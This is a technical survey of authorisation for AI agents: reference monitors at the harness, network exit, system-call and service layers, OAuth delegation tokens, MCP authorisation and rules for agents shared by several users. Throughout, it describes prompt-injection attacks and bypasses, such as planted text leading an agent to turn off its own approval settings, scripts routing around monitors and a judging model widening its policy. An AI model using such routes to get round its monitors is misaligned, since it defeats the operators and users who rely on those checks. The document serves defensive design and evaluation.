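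Different interfaces may lead to the same data. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a monitor guards the dialog box that grants access to a code repository, but a command-line program reaches the same records through an unguarded handler. The paper's reference system has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces (graphical, command line, programming interface, script and MCP), which makes 60 routes to guard.

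### The network exit

An operator can cover more of these routes by checking traffic as it leaves the machine. If the operator forces all of the agent's connections through one exit, a monitor there receives requests from scripts and child processes as well as from declared tools. This monitor can't stop a script from deleting local files, because that produces no network traffic.

Encryption also limits what the monitor can read in network traffic. Joos and Pradel observe that installing a package from a public registry and sending stolen data to an attacker may both appear as an encrypted connection to some address on port 443. To read the web address and content of a request, the monitor has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which requires the agent's machine to accept the monitor's certificate. Some programs avoid this by using a newer protocol called QUIC. *ShieldNet* (2026),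 which detects malicious tools from their network behaviour alone, forces those programs back to an older protocol.

A decrypted request to a mail service may contain the recipient and the attachment, but it may not identify the employee the agent is acting for, because the agent could be using one account for everyone. A list of approved destinations limits the agent only loosely, since a mail service that delivers to the supplier will usually deliver to anyone else.

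### System calls

Programs need system calls to read files, start processes and open connections, so a monitor at this level covers effects on the local machine that a network monitor misses. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer monitors coding agents this way. It uses a Linux filtering feature that makes the kernel, the core of the operating system, hold each relevant system call until a separate program allows or refuses it. If the call is refused, the tool receives an ordinary permission error and often continues without the file or connection it requested. In the patch-checking example, the deletion fails but the check still runs.

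A single coding task produces thousands of system calls, so AgentBouncer tries quick checks first. It checks whether it has already decided the same request, then consults a profile of 60 rules for routine operations such as running system programs. A language model judges whether the access in each remaining request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. On average, only 7.8 of about 28,000 decisions per task reached that model. A network proxy supplies the web address and content that a connection request lacks.

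The test set combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of getting the agent to carry them out: instructions in the prompt, a malicious tool, a planted script and a poisoned repository. Without protection, 99.41% of these 340 attacks succeeded, compared with 10.59% under AgentBouncer. When there was no attack, AgentBouncer mistakenly refused 3.42% of tool calls at least once, but only 0.25% failed as a result. The agent solved about as many tasks as before (72.94% against 71.47%), but the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60.

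Most of the protection comes from refusing by default, and the language model mainly lets the agent complete more tasks. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks. But because the model makes some of the access decisions, other people's text can influence them. AgentBouncer withholds tool outputs from the model but shows it the user's task and the agent's stated reason for the call. Attacks that put text into the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks.

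The judging model also gets much of its information from the harness above it, which tells AgentBouncer when each tool call starts and ends and what its arguments are. Without these reports, the monitor could detect that a process was trying to write to a file but could not tell which request the write belonged to. Even with them, the monitor checks whether an access suits the task, not whether the person who set the task has a right to the data.

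### Holding effects at the boundary

*Kairos* puts the monitor around the agent's whole environment. The agent runs in a small virtual machine with only three channels to the outside: one for files in the working directory, one for the network and one for the user's terminal. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent reach the monitor as the same file operations and network requests. The method does not require modifying the agent, so it also works with closed-source products.

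The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision. Suppose an agent setting up a repository follows an attacker's guide and tries to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. The monitor defers its decision and stores the hook in a temporary layer that only the agent can see, and the agent continues. When the agent next saves a new version, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The monitor refuses the transmission under its policy and now has evidence to discard the hook as well.

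Whether and how the monitor can defer a decision depends on the effect of the call. The monitor can stage changes to files and later apply or delete them. It can hold a request that changes something on a server and give the agent a stand-in answer. A request that fetches a page needs an immediate decision because the agent can't continue without the content.

The policy first checks whether a rule forbids the effect. It then checks whether the values that control the effect, such as a recipient or a command, came from a trusted source, and whether the destination may receive the data. If both checks pass, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise a separate judge, by default another language model, decides. The judge can approve only effects that the policy has deferred, so it cannot override a refusal.

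On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attempts to plant instructions in an agent's material, this procedure cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. With no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about the same as without protection (82.7%). The completion rate fell to 42.7% when every deferred effect counted as refused. In a related benchmark with a smaller model, an attacker that rewrote its instructions after each failure succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The isolation layer added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per network request.

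The attack figures and the delays come from different set-ups. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so there was no real boundary to monitor. Instead, the researchers wrote an adapter that turned each simulated call into an event containing the tool's name and arguments. At a real boundary, the monitor would get only file paths, destinations and content. The results are therefore good evidence for the decision procedure, but they don't show how well it would work with the more limited information available there.

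*Kairos* separates confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that no effect leaves the virtual machine until the monitor releases it, except traffic to the company that runs the model, which the monitor logs and lets through. This holds even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the three channels are the only ones and the isolation works. Authorisation, the choice of what to release, has no such guarantee. It also assumes that the person who sets the task is the operator who writes the policy, so the published design has no separate rows for an intern and a director.

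### The service that owns the data

A database or mail service is the last place where a call can be checked, and the hardest for the agent to avoid. The agent has to go through the service to read or change its data, whether it uses a tool, a script or a browser. The service also has the complete request and the current state of the data.

Zhu and Wang place their final check where the agent can neither avoid nor alter it. An earlier check issues a ticket that is valid for one use and one request, on behalf of one party and by one route. If an agent obtains a ticket for the graphical interface and presents it through the command line, the final check rejects it, because the two routes may fill in missing settings differently. The agent must then request a new ticket for the command line. In tests on a reference implementation, an independent checker found no errors in 3,464 recorded runs.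 The design's guarantees cover only routes that the operator has listed, and no method can prove that the list for a real computer is complete.

A service can protect only its own data. Once the agent has read the budget with permission, the finance database cannot check what the agent sends by email. The service also identifies the caller by the credential, even though it receives every argument of the call. If that credential is the agent's own, the check is in the right place but uses the agent's row of the access matrix instead of the row for the person it acts for.

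### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

Anderson required that nobody subject to the monitor be able to alter it. A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how an agent can break this rule with only permission to edit files. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the discoverer's account, explains that the agent could change the project settings that decided whether its own actions needed approval. Text planted in a project could therefore lead the agent to turn off approvals and run commands on the developer's machine. Even a flawless approval step would not have prevented this, because the agent could turn it off. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, dates from August 2025 and lists versions of Visual Studio 2022 before 17.14.12 as affected, according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database.

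Putting the monitor in a separate process helps only if the agent can't control that process. If both run under the same account on a laptop, a shell command may be able to stop the monitor or edit its files. AgentBouncer runs the untrusted tools in a container separate from the monitor. When AgentBouncer runs directly on a developer's machine, it must rely on its own rules to keep tools away from its files.

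The policy needs the same protection as the program. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. This applies to the first draft of the rules, the values loaded at the start of a session and every later refresh. Suppose a payment monitor refreshes its list of approved accounts from a supplier database that the agent can edit. The agent could add an account with one permitted call and pay it with another, without altering the monitor. *Agenra* similarly installs its rules before the task starts, in a form that tool responses cannot change.

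Not all designs meet this condition. The firewall by Yuan and colleagues lets operators describe a policy in ordinary language and has a model translate it into rules. A careful person could review the rules, but a model would still have written them. To save time, AgentBouncer lets its judging model extend an approval from one file to a whole folder. In one test, the model approved a harmless read of processor information and extended the approval to the system folder that contained it. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder without a check. The damage was slight, but the model had widened the policy during the run.

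### Credentials and signing keys

An agent that has a credential can bypass the monitor with a script that finds the credential in a file or setting and connects to the service directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company's deployment in which an audit found credentials scattered through start-up and configuration files. The company moved them into a companion container next to each agent. The agent sends its request to the companion, which adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the companion but can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

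*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) turns this idea into conditions an operator can test from inside the agent's sandbox. Code there must not be able to read the credential from its settings, its own requests or the usual places on disk. The vault must attach the credential only to requests for the intended service. The sandbox must also have no cloud identity of its own, because the agent could use that instead of the vault. Hiding credentials from every tool is difficult, and Joshi lists it among the problems his harness has not solved.

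Keys that sign transactions need at least as much care, because a valid signature may move money irreversibly. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends a separate signing service or dedicated hardware, so that the full key is never in the agent's memory. But a signer that signs everything it receives protects only the key. In *CapSeal* (2026), the component that holds the secrets therefore also limits their use. The agent receives permission for particular kinds of request, and that component checks and records each use.

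### Approvals and logs

When a person approves an action, the monitor has to record exactly what the approval covers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which Alice approves an email reply, and the monitor records that the agent may use the "send" tool once. Before sending the reply, the agent reads a planted instruction and sends private data. The monitor allows this because the approval covered any use of the tool. It then blocks Alice's real reply because the approval has already been used. If the monitor had tied the approval to the exact arguments, it would have refused the planted call and allowed the reply.

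Real products have had this weakness. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the effect the agent actually produced. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. Requiring the call's arguments to match the approved ones exactly would not help with those five, because the call could be identical even though the approver had withdrawn consent or the file had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking again at the moment the change becomes permanent, which favours placing the check at the service itself.

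The drawback of exact approvals is that people have to approve actions more often. Silverlock compares this to a Windows feature that showed confirmation prompts so often that users stopped reading them. His design lets routine actions within a predefined task go ahead and requires a person's approval only for high-risk ones.

A log of these decisions is useful for an investigation only if the agent could not write or edit it. The monitors should produce the entries, because text that misleads a model into a harmful action can also mislead it about what it did. Yuan and colleagues and Kodathala both store a hash with each entry, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole database could rewrite the log and recompute every hash, so Kodathala advises operators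 to keep a copy of the latest one in a separate system. For questions about authority, each entry must also record the originating principal, because a list of actions by "the assistant" would not show who had asked for them.

### One principal across several monitors

A monitor placed lower in the agent's own system is harder to avoid but has less information about the purpose of an action. A rule in the harness can refer to an employee, an operation and a record, while the corresponding rule at the system boundary refers to a path or an address and the data sent there. *Kairos* therefore treats checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary as complementary. The service that owns the data has the full request, but it protects only its own records and depends on other systems for the user's identity.

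An organisation therefore needs more than one monitor. For the budget email, the harness could check whether this employee may send this file to this supplier. The sandbox could let scripts connect only to the gateway, and the mail service could check the employee's rights again. Then a mistake in just one of these places would not let the message out.

In an example from Silverlock, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. When the report arrives, the harness keeps it from the model until both the harness and the network exit have closed the routes to outside parties. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support request at the processor. The harness rejects the tool call that would do this, and the network exit would also refuse a direct connection. Both use the same record of what the task has read, so if that record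 is unavailable, both must refuse.

The monitors must also check each task against the same person's authority. If the harness checks the intern's rights but the network exit and the database check only the assistant's account, a script that avoids the harness can reach everything the assistant can. The lower monitors can't rely on a name sent from the sandbox, because a script could supply a false one. One solution is to give each principal's task its own sandbox and credential. A monitor outside can then attribute everything that leaves a sandbox to one person without interpreting the individual actions. Silverlock fixes the authority for each task before it starts, but acknowledges that the design does not solve the case of an agent serving a whole team in one conversation, where a file operation at the boundary could be for anyone in the channel.

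## Carrying a user's authority to the tool

A mail service can check an intern's rights only if the call includes reliable evidence that the agent is acting for that intern. On the web, this evidence is usually an access token, a piece of data that a program attaches to its requests. OAuth, the usual framework for such tokens, involves three programs. The authorisation server signs the user in, obtains consent and issues a token. The client, here the agent's harness, sends the token with each request. The resource server, here the tool, checks the token before it acts.

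### Service accounts, impersonation and delegation

Suppose the intern asks the assistant to read a personnel record. The harness could send the call under the assistant's service account, with the intern's own token, or with a token that identifies both of them:

| How the call arrives | Whose rights the tool can check | What the tool's log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | The assistant's | The assistant read the record |
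| The intern's own token (impersonation) | The intern's | The intern read the record |
| A token that identifies both (delegation) | The intern's and the assistant's | The assistant read the record for the intern |

With a service account, the harness could add the intern's name as an ordinary argument, but the tool would have no proof of it.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard RFC 8693, explains that when A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is indistinguishable from B there. An authorisation server can still restrict the token to a narrow scope, a short time or a single use. With impersonation, the personnel system checks the right row, but it can't apply a stricter rule to agents than to people, such as a ban on bulk downloads by the assistant. An investigator also can't tell from the system's log whether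 the intern or a hijacked assistant opened the record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as a common problem and recommends replacing impersonation with delegation.

Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the user has given it some authority. The tool can require that both the intern and the assistant have permission to read the record. But the token doesn't prove that the intern wanted this particular call. If a planted instruction causes the call, the harness may attach the same token, and the log will still show that the assistant acted for the intern.

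### Exchanging one token for another

To get a delegated token under RFC 8693, the harness sends the authorisation server a subject token, which represents the intern, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It can also specify the service it will call and the scope it needs. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and decides whether to issue a new token. The intern's token may contain a "may_act" entry naming a party allowed to act for the intern, and the server can use this in its decision.

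The assistant may then pass the job to a sub-agent, which needs a token of its own. Here is an invented example of what that token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://personnel.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "records:read",
  "sub": "intern@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" identifies the subject, the intern. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, the records agent making the call. The "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier actor, the assistant. The other entries are the server that issued the token, the service it is for, its expiry time (in seconds since 1970) and its scope.

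A tool that receives this token must base its access decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only".

This rule matters for chains of agents. Suppose a research agent that reads strangers' web pages asks the records agent for a personnel file. The research agent's name appears in the nested entry, but the personnel system must not refuse the call on that ground. If the research agent's involvement should reduce what the call can do, the authorisation server has to narrow the top-level scope when it issues the next token. The standard allows this but does not require it.

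The nested names can still go into a log, but their value as evidence depends on the servers that issued the tokens along the way. The draft standard *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and validating the path from one exchange to the next, and proposes six formats for doing so. Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), aims to make different types of token represent the actor in the same way.

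### Stolen and misdirected tokens

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A malicious calendar tool could therefore try the token it receives on the personnel system. RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators*, prevents this through audience binding. The client specifies the address of the intended service when it requests a token, the authorisation server ties the token to that service, and every other service rejects it. Audience binding does not stop a thief from using a stolen calendar token on the calendar itself.

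RFC 9449, *Demonstrating Proof of Possession*, guards against the use of stolen tokens. The client holds a private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to it. With each request, the client signs a short proof that contains the web address, the HTTP method (such as GET or POST), the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. A thief who has only the token can't produce the proof.

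The proof does not cover the body of the request, where an MCP call puts the tool's arguments. Calls to different tools on one server use the same address and method, so a proof for reading an invoice and a proof for paying it would differ only in the time and the identifier. Encryption keeps outsiders from changing the request in transit, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic could change the payee and forward the call with a valid proof. If a tool's arguments must be protected against such changes, a signature or hash needs to cover them.

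The proof also doesn't help against hijacking, because the hijacked agent's own harness holds the key and signs the request. Every exchange must also preserve the binding. McGuinness, in *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*, warns that if an authorisation server leaves the key out of the token it issues, the tool can't enforce the restriction.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

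The Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation specification of 28 July 2026 builds on OAuth. In OAuth terms, an MCP server is the resource server, and the program that connects an agent to it is the client. Authorisation is optional, but servers that support it and communicate over HTTP "should" follow the specification. Servers that run as local programs should instead take credentials from their environment, so they act with whatever credentials they find on the machine. This suits one person's laptop, but on a machine that serves many people it amounts to a shared service account.

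Where the specification applies, the client must include a token in every HTTP request, which fits the principle of complete mediation. It must also specify the intended server when it requests a token, even if the authorisation server ignores this. The MCP server must reject tokens that are invalid, expired or intended for another service. Other points are only recommendations, such as requesting no more scope than an operation needs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also recommends short-lived tokens.

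*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

An MCP server often has to call a further service, such as a calendar provider if the server offers calendar tools. The server must not pass on the token it received, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The provider may have traffic limits or other checks that depend on the token's intended recipient, and a forwarded token could bypass them. The provider's log may attribute the request to the wrong source. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it at the others.

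The MCP server must use a separate token issued by the provider's authorisation server, but the specification leaves open whose authority that token must represent. A token exchange could preserve the user's identity, while a token for the server's own account would lose it. In 2025, South found that this step often relied on custom code. A system can therefore follow the MCP specification and still reach the data under a service account.

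A server that connects clients to another company's service can also extend a user's consent to a program the user never approved. Suppose the server uses one fixed identifier with that company for all its clients. A user approves the connection once, and the company stores the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a new client with the server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker gets a code to exchange for access as that user. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires the server to obtain the user's consent separately for each client.

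The same rules cover tools that keep state between calls, such as a shopping cart. The server gives the agent an identifier for the cart, and the agent passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls. The server must not accept the identifier as proof of identity. It should store the cart under the user's identity from the verified token and refuse the identifier if anyone else presents it.

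### Letting the employer decide

In the usual OAuth flow, employees approve connections one at a time. The company's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in, has no record of these connections (Parecki, 2025, *ID Token Authz Grant*). An optional MCP extension lets the identity provider decide which connections to allow. According to *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), the extension became stable in June 2026, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting it.

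Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes how to carry a user's authority to the tool. The harness sends the identity provider proof that the employee has signed in. If company policy allows the connection, the provider returns a signed assertion. In the example, the assertion lists the employee (Alice), the application (a finance agent), one MCP server and permission to read notes. It expires after five minutes and can be used only once. The harness presents it to the MCP server's authorisation server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token.

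This token also lasts five minutes in the example, and it comes without a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. When the access token expires, the harness has to ask the identity provider for another assertion, so the company can end Alice's access by refusing that request.

The extension mainly controls which people and applications may connect to which servers. The server receives the identities of the user and the application, but the application's identifier doesn't distinguish between its sub-agents. Once the finance agent has its token, the identity provider isn't involved in individual calls. According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth*, Claude can issue the assertion in place of the customer's identity provider. The MCP server then relies on Claude's record of who the user is.

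### Effective authority

Even a token for the right user can permit too much, because the agent, the task and the operator impose limits as well. If each set below contains pairs of an operation and an object, the effective authority at the start of a task is

E₀ = R_user ∩ R_agent ∩ R_task ∩ R_operator.

R_user comes from the row of the originating principal in the access matrix, and R_agent from the agent's row. R_task contains what the task needs, and R_operator contains what the operator allows through this agent. The monitor allows a call only if its operation and object are in all four sets. Suppose a finance manager asks for a summary of invoices:

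| Operation | User | Agent | Task | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice inbox | yes | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Pay an invoice | yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| Read the payroll | yes | no | no | yes | refuse |
| Delete an invoice | yes | yes | no | no | refuse |

The limit on the task blocks a planted request for payment, which the manager's rights alone would allow. (If a call serves several people at once, R_user itself needs a definition, which is a separate problem.)

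When an agent passes part of its task to a sub-agent, the new limits Lᵢ apply on top of the existing authority:

Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ ∩ Lᵢ.

Eᵢ is the intersection of Eᵢ₋₁ with another set, so it is contained in Eᵢ₋₁. This holds at every hop, so the last sub-agent in a chain can do nothing outside E₀. For example, a payment sub-agent may have an account that can pay anyone, but it can't make payments while working on the invoice summary.

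This result holds only if trusted software computes the intersection at every hop. If the payment sub-agent can call the bank with its own credential, Eᵢ no longer limits it. Like the rest of the policy, R_task must not come from the running model.

OAuth tokens can be too coarse to represent such a set exactly. Jones and colleagues explain that a client requesting several scopes at several services is requesting every combination of them. Suppose an agent has to read the payroll and write an email. A single token for "read" and "write" at both services would also allow it to change the payroll. With a separate token for each service, it could read the payroll but not change it.

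Authority can also grow over time, even though it shrinks along a chain. When a token's scope is too small for an operation, an MCP server should return an error that specifies the required scope. The client can then request a new token that adds the missing scopes to its earlier ones, which is called step-up authorisation. If a planted instruction prompted the operation, the client may request authority for the attacker's purpose. A monitor that keeps R_task fixed would still refuse the call.

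### Tests with a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi ask whether an agent can exceed its delegated authority when an attacker controls everything its model writes. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this purpose. They consider four threats: misuse of legitimate authority, stolen tokens, escalation through prompt injection, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derive eight requirements, including authority that narrows at each hop, tokens tied to their holder, revocation, and decisions made outside the model.

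The paper reports a test of the agent framework LangGraph with a scripted agent, a code inspection of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and an analysis of the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks met any of the eight requirements by default. MCP met some in part, but it did not narrow authority at each hop or record delegation between agents. Two of the paper's tables give different ratings for MCP's coverage of key rotation, revocation and audit, so those ratings are uncertain.

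Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a service between the agents and the tools, in about 160 lines of Python. At each hop, it issues a new short-lived token with narrower authority, tied to the agent that receives it. The broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

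The 8,100 is the size of the simulated environment, so the ratio between the two figures means little. The more useful finding is that what the sub-agent could reach depended on its task, not on the size of the system. The test used no live model, and the broker's code is not public. The broker can stop only misuse that falls outside the delegated authority. In a further test, an attacker who could present the victim's machine identity could use a stolen token, so the protection is only as strong as the system that issues those identities.

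Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds limits on combinations of actions. An agent may need to read confidential files and to send external email, but doing both in one session could leak the files. Muruaga represents a scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data and X the forbidden pairs of actions. When authority passes to another agent, the two scopes combine as

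S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

As agents delegate to sub-agents, permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an attacker can affect never grows from one hop to the next. The proof also covers a budget for risky actions, provided each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. Otherwise an agent could get a new budget by starting a sub-agent.

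To test the design without depending on a model's resistance to manipulation, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test *Kairos*. The design stopped all attacks that send data or money out, which had succeeded 75–100% of the time without protection. It cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used a type of action that the real task also needed.

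In a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the monitor blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the policy, 39.9% of them succeeded, so the result depends on someone having listed every dangerous combination. Of the attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% still succeeded, because that action was within the agent's scope and the monitor does not check ordinary arguments. (It does tie a person's approval of a high-impact action to a hash of the arguments.)

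The monitor also does not track actions across sessions, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next. The monitor blocked some legitimate work too. Over 949 combinations, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when high-impact actions went to simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points when the monitor refused those actions outright.

### When the user is absent or loses the right

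An agent that runs a report every night needs the user's authority while the user is asleep. RFC 8693 allows the authorisation server to issue a refresh token in such cases. MCP clients may request one, but they must not assume they will get it. Anyone who steals a refresh token may be able to obtain new access tokens for a long time, so it needs at least as much protection as a password.

The schedule should store the identity of the person who requested the report, not a copy of that person's rights. If an intern schedules a weekly report in March and changes departments in June, the July report should run with the rights the intern has in July. For jobs that don't belong to any one employee, such as a company-wide backup, the originating principal is the operator, and the log should show that.

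A scheduled task may also reach a step that nobody approved in advance. South recommends a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent's software sends an approval request to the user's phone or another device. The agent can continue with other work until the user answers. The request can describe the proposed action, which helps when the user set up the task days earlier.

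Rights may also change while a task is running. By Saltzer and Schroeder's standard, an access token is suspect because it stores the result of an earlier check. If the intern's rights are revoked and the personnel system relies only on the token's scope, the intern keeps access until the token expires. The change takes effect at once if the system instead reads the intern's identity from the token and looks up the current rights for each call. An impersonation token would also allow this lookup, but a service account would not.

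Short token lifetimes limit the delay between withdrawing a user's rights and ending the agent's access only if they also apply to exchanged tokens. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old one does not generally revoke the new one. Even then, repeated exchanges can lengthen the delay. Suppose every token lasts for a time L, and the authorisation server doesn't check the user's rights again during an exchange. If the company withdraws those rights just after the assistant receives its token, the assistant can still exchange it just before it expires for a sub-agent's token, which lasts until about 2L. Each further exchange can add up to L, so access can last for up to (n + 1)L after n exchanges, which is 15 minutes for five-minute tokens and two exchanges.

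The authorisation server can prevent this by checking the user's rights at each exchange, or by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. The broker by Dantuluri and Sundi also checks for revocation on every call and rejects a token if the company has revoked the one above it in the chain. This stops the sub-agents too, but every call then depends on the broker being available and having an up-to-date list of revocations.

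When someone leaves the company, cancelling their tokens may not be enough, because their agents may have their own accounts. South recommends deleting a decommissioned agent's identity from every connected system. An agent that colleagues still need should get a new owner, and its scheduled tasks should then use the new owner's rights.

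## Whose authority counts when several people share an agent

An agent in a team channel serves Alice and Bob, but only Alice is allowed to see the company's revenue figures. Alice asks it to check a planning thread against the figures and send her a private summary. The agent reads the figures from the finance database and sends her the summary. Bob, who wrote some of the messages in that thread, then asks in the channel whether the team can afford another designer.

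The figures are still in the agent's prompt, so the model can answer Bob by proposing another database read or by using the numbers it already has.

### Why the model cannot name the requester

If the harness tells the model to write the requester's name into every tool call, Bob's text could change that name, because the model's output depends on the whole prompt. Often no single person caused the call. Here the agent replies only because Bob asked a question, using figures it has only because of Alice's request.

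The prompt format makes it harder for a model to tell whose authority applies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the model interfaces they tested had only one "user" role, so they had to put everyone's messages in that role and label each with a name. A harness can take the names from the chat platform's login, but the model still receives them as ordinary text.

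A harness can therefore reliably record whose text is in the prompt and who will receive the output, but not whose text caused that output.

### Six candidate rules

The table below tests six rules on four events. The first three events come from the case above. In the fourth, Bob asks the agent to change the revenue forecast and report the result only to Alice. Alice is allowed to change the forecast, but Bob is not. A finance director with access to all of this installed the agent, and everyone is allowed to post in the channel.

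| Whose rights the monitor checks | Alice's private summary | New database read to answer Bob | Channel reply using figures already in the prompt | Bob's change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Desired result* | *allow* | *refuse* | *refuse* | *refuse* |
| The last speaker | allow | refuse | allow | refuse |
| Whoever installed the agent | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Any one person in the channel | allow | allow | allow | allow |
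| Everyone in the channel (common rights) | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| All who influenced the call | refuse | refuse | allow | refuse |
| All who will see the result | allow | refuse | refuse | allow |

Kodathala's gateway checks the last speaker's rights. This is simple, but the result depends on timing. If Bob asks for the change to the forecast and Alice writes "thanks" before the agent acts, the agent acts with Alice's rights. A harness can prevent this by tying each run of the agent to the message that started it. Bob could still hijack the agent by hiding an instruction in the thread and waiting for Alice to request a summary.

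The installer's rights are a poor choice because everyone in the channel gets them. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a chief financial officer who installs an agent in a Slack channel under the officer's own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget, the agent opens salary schedules that the officer may read, and the whole channel learns the chief executive's salary. (Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access-control software.) If an intern had installed the agent, it would have only the intern's rights, and Alice couldn't use it for her own work.

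If an agent may make any tool call that at least one person in the channel is authorized to make, the check recreates Tymshare's combined test. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which presents a framework for building rules into agent systems, calls this unsafe as a silent default.

If the agent can use only the rights that everyone in the channel shares, the figures stay out of the prompt, unless they were there before Bob joined. But Alice can't get her summary from this agent at all, even privately, and the agent can read fewer files as the channel grows. If each of 20 members had an independent 95% chance of being allowed to read a given file, the chance that all 20 could read it would be only 36%. Real permissions overlap more than that, because colleagues often have similar jobs.

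If a call needs the authority of everyone who influenced it, Bob's hidden instruction fails, since his text can't lead the agent to do anything he may not do himself. But Alice loses her summary, because Bob's messages are in the thread. The rule also fails to protect the figures if only Alice has written in the channel and she asks the agent to post them there. She is the only contributor and may read them, so the rule allows the post, and Bob can then read the figures in the channel.

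Checking that everyone who will see a result is allowed to see it works well for controlling who learns what, but it is the wrong test for changing a record. The rule would let Bob change a forecast because Alice is allowed to see the new version, even if Bob has no authority to change it.

### Acting and disclosing

A monitor therefore needs one rule for acting and another for disclosing. Let I be the people whose text may have influenced a call, V the people who will receive its output, and D the data on which the output depends. In the notation of the access matrix, a call that performs operation o on object x may go ahead if

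o ∈ M[i, x] for every i in I, and

read ∈ M[v, d] for every v in V and every d in D.

A reply in the channel passes the acting rule if the contributors may post there, and the disclosure rule if the members may read what the reply is based on. A monitor that applies both rules refuses everything in the table that it should, but it also refuses Alice's summary, because Bob contributed to the thread. Alice could get the summary if the harness treated the thread only as material to summarise and fixed the calls needed for the summary in advance, so that Bob's text could not change them.

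The disclosure rule is difficult to apply because D is hard to determine. The agent might answer Bob with "yes, comfortably", which contains no figure but depends on one. Labels that follow data through the prompt can give a cautious estimate of D, although Silverlock at Cloudflare says nobody can yet build a labelling system that works end to end.

Kolhe proposes an earlier check that doesn't need D. Before the agent retrieves anything, an authorisation service works out what every recipient may read and gives the agent a credential limited to that. The salary schedules then never enter the prompt. For a message to the whole channel, the credential covers only the members' common rights. For a private answer to Alice, the service could use her rights alone, but the answer would have to come from a separate prompt. Otherwise, the figures would still be in the shared prompt when Bob asks his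 question.

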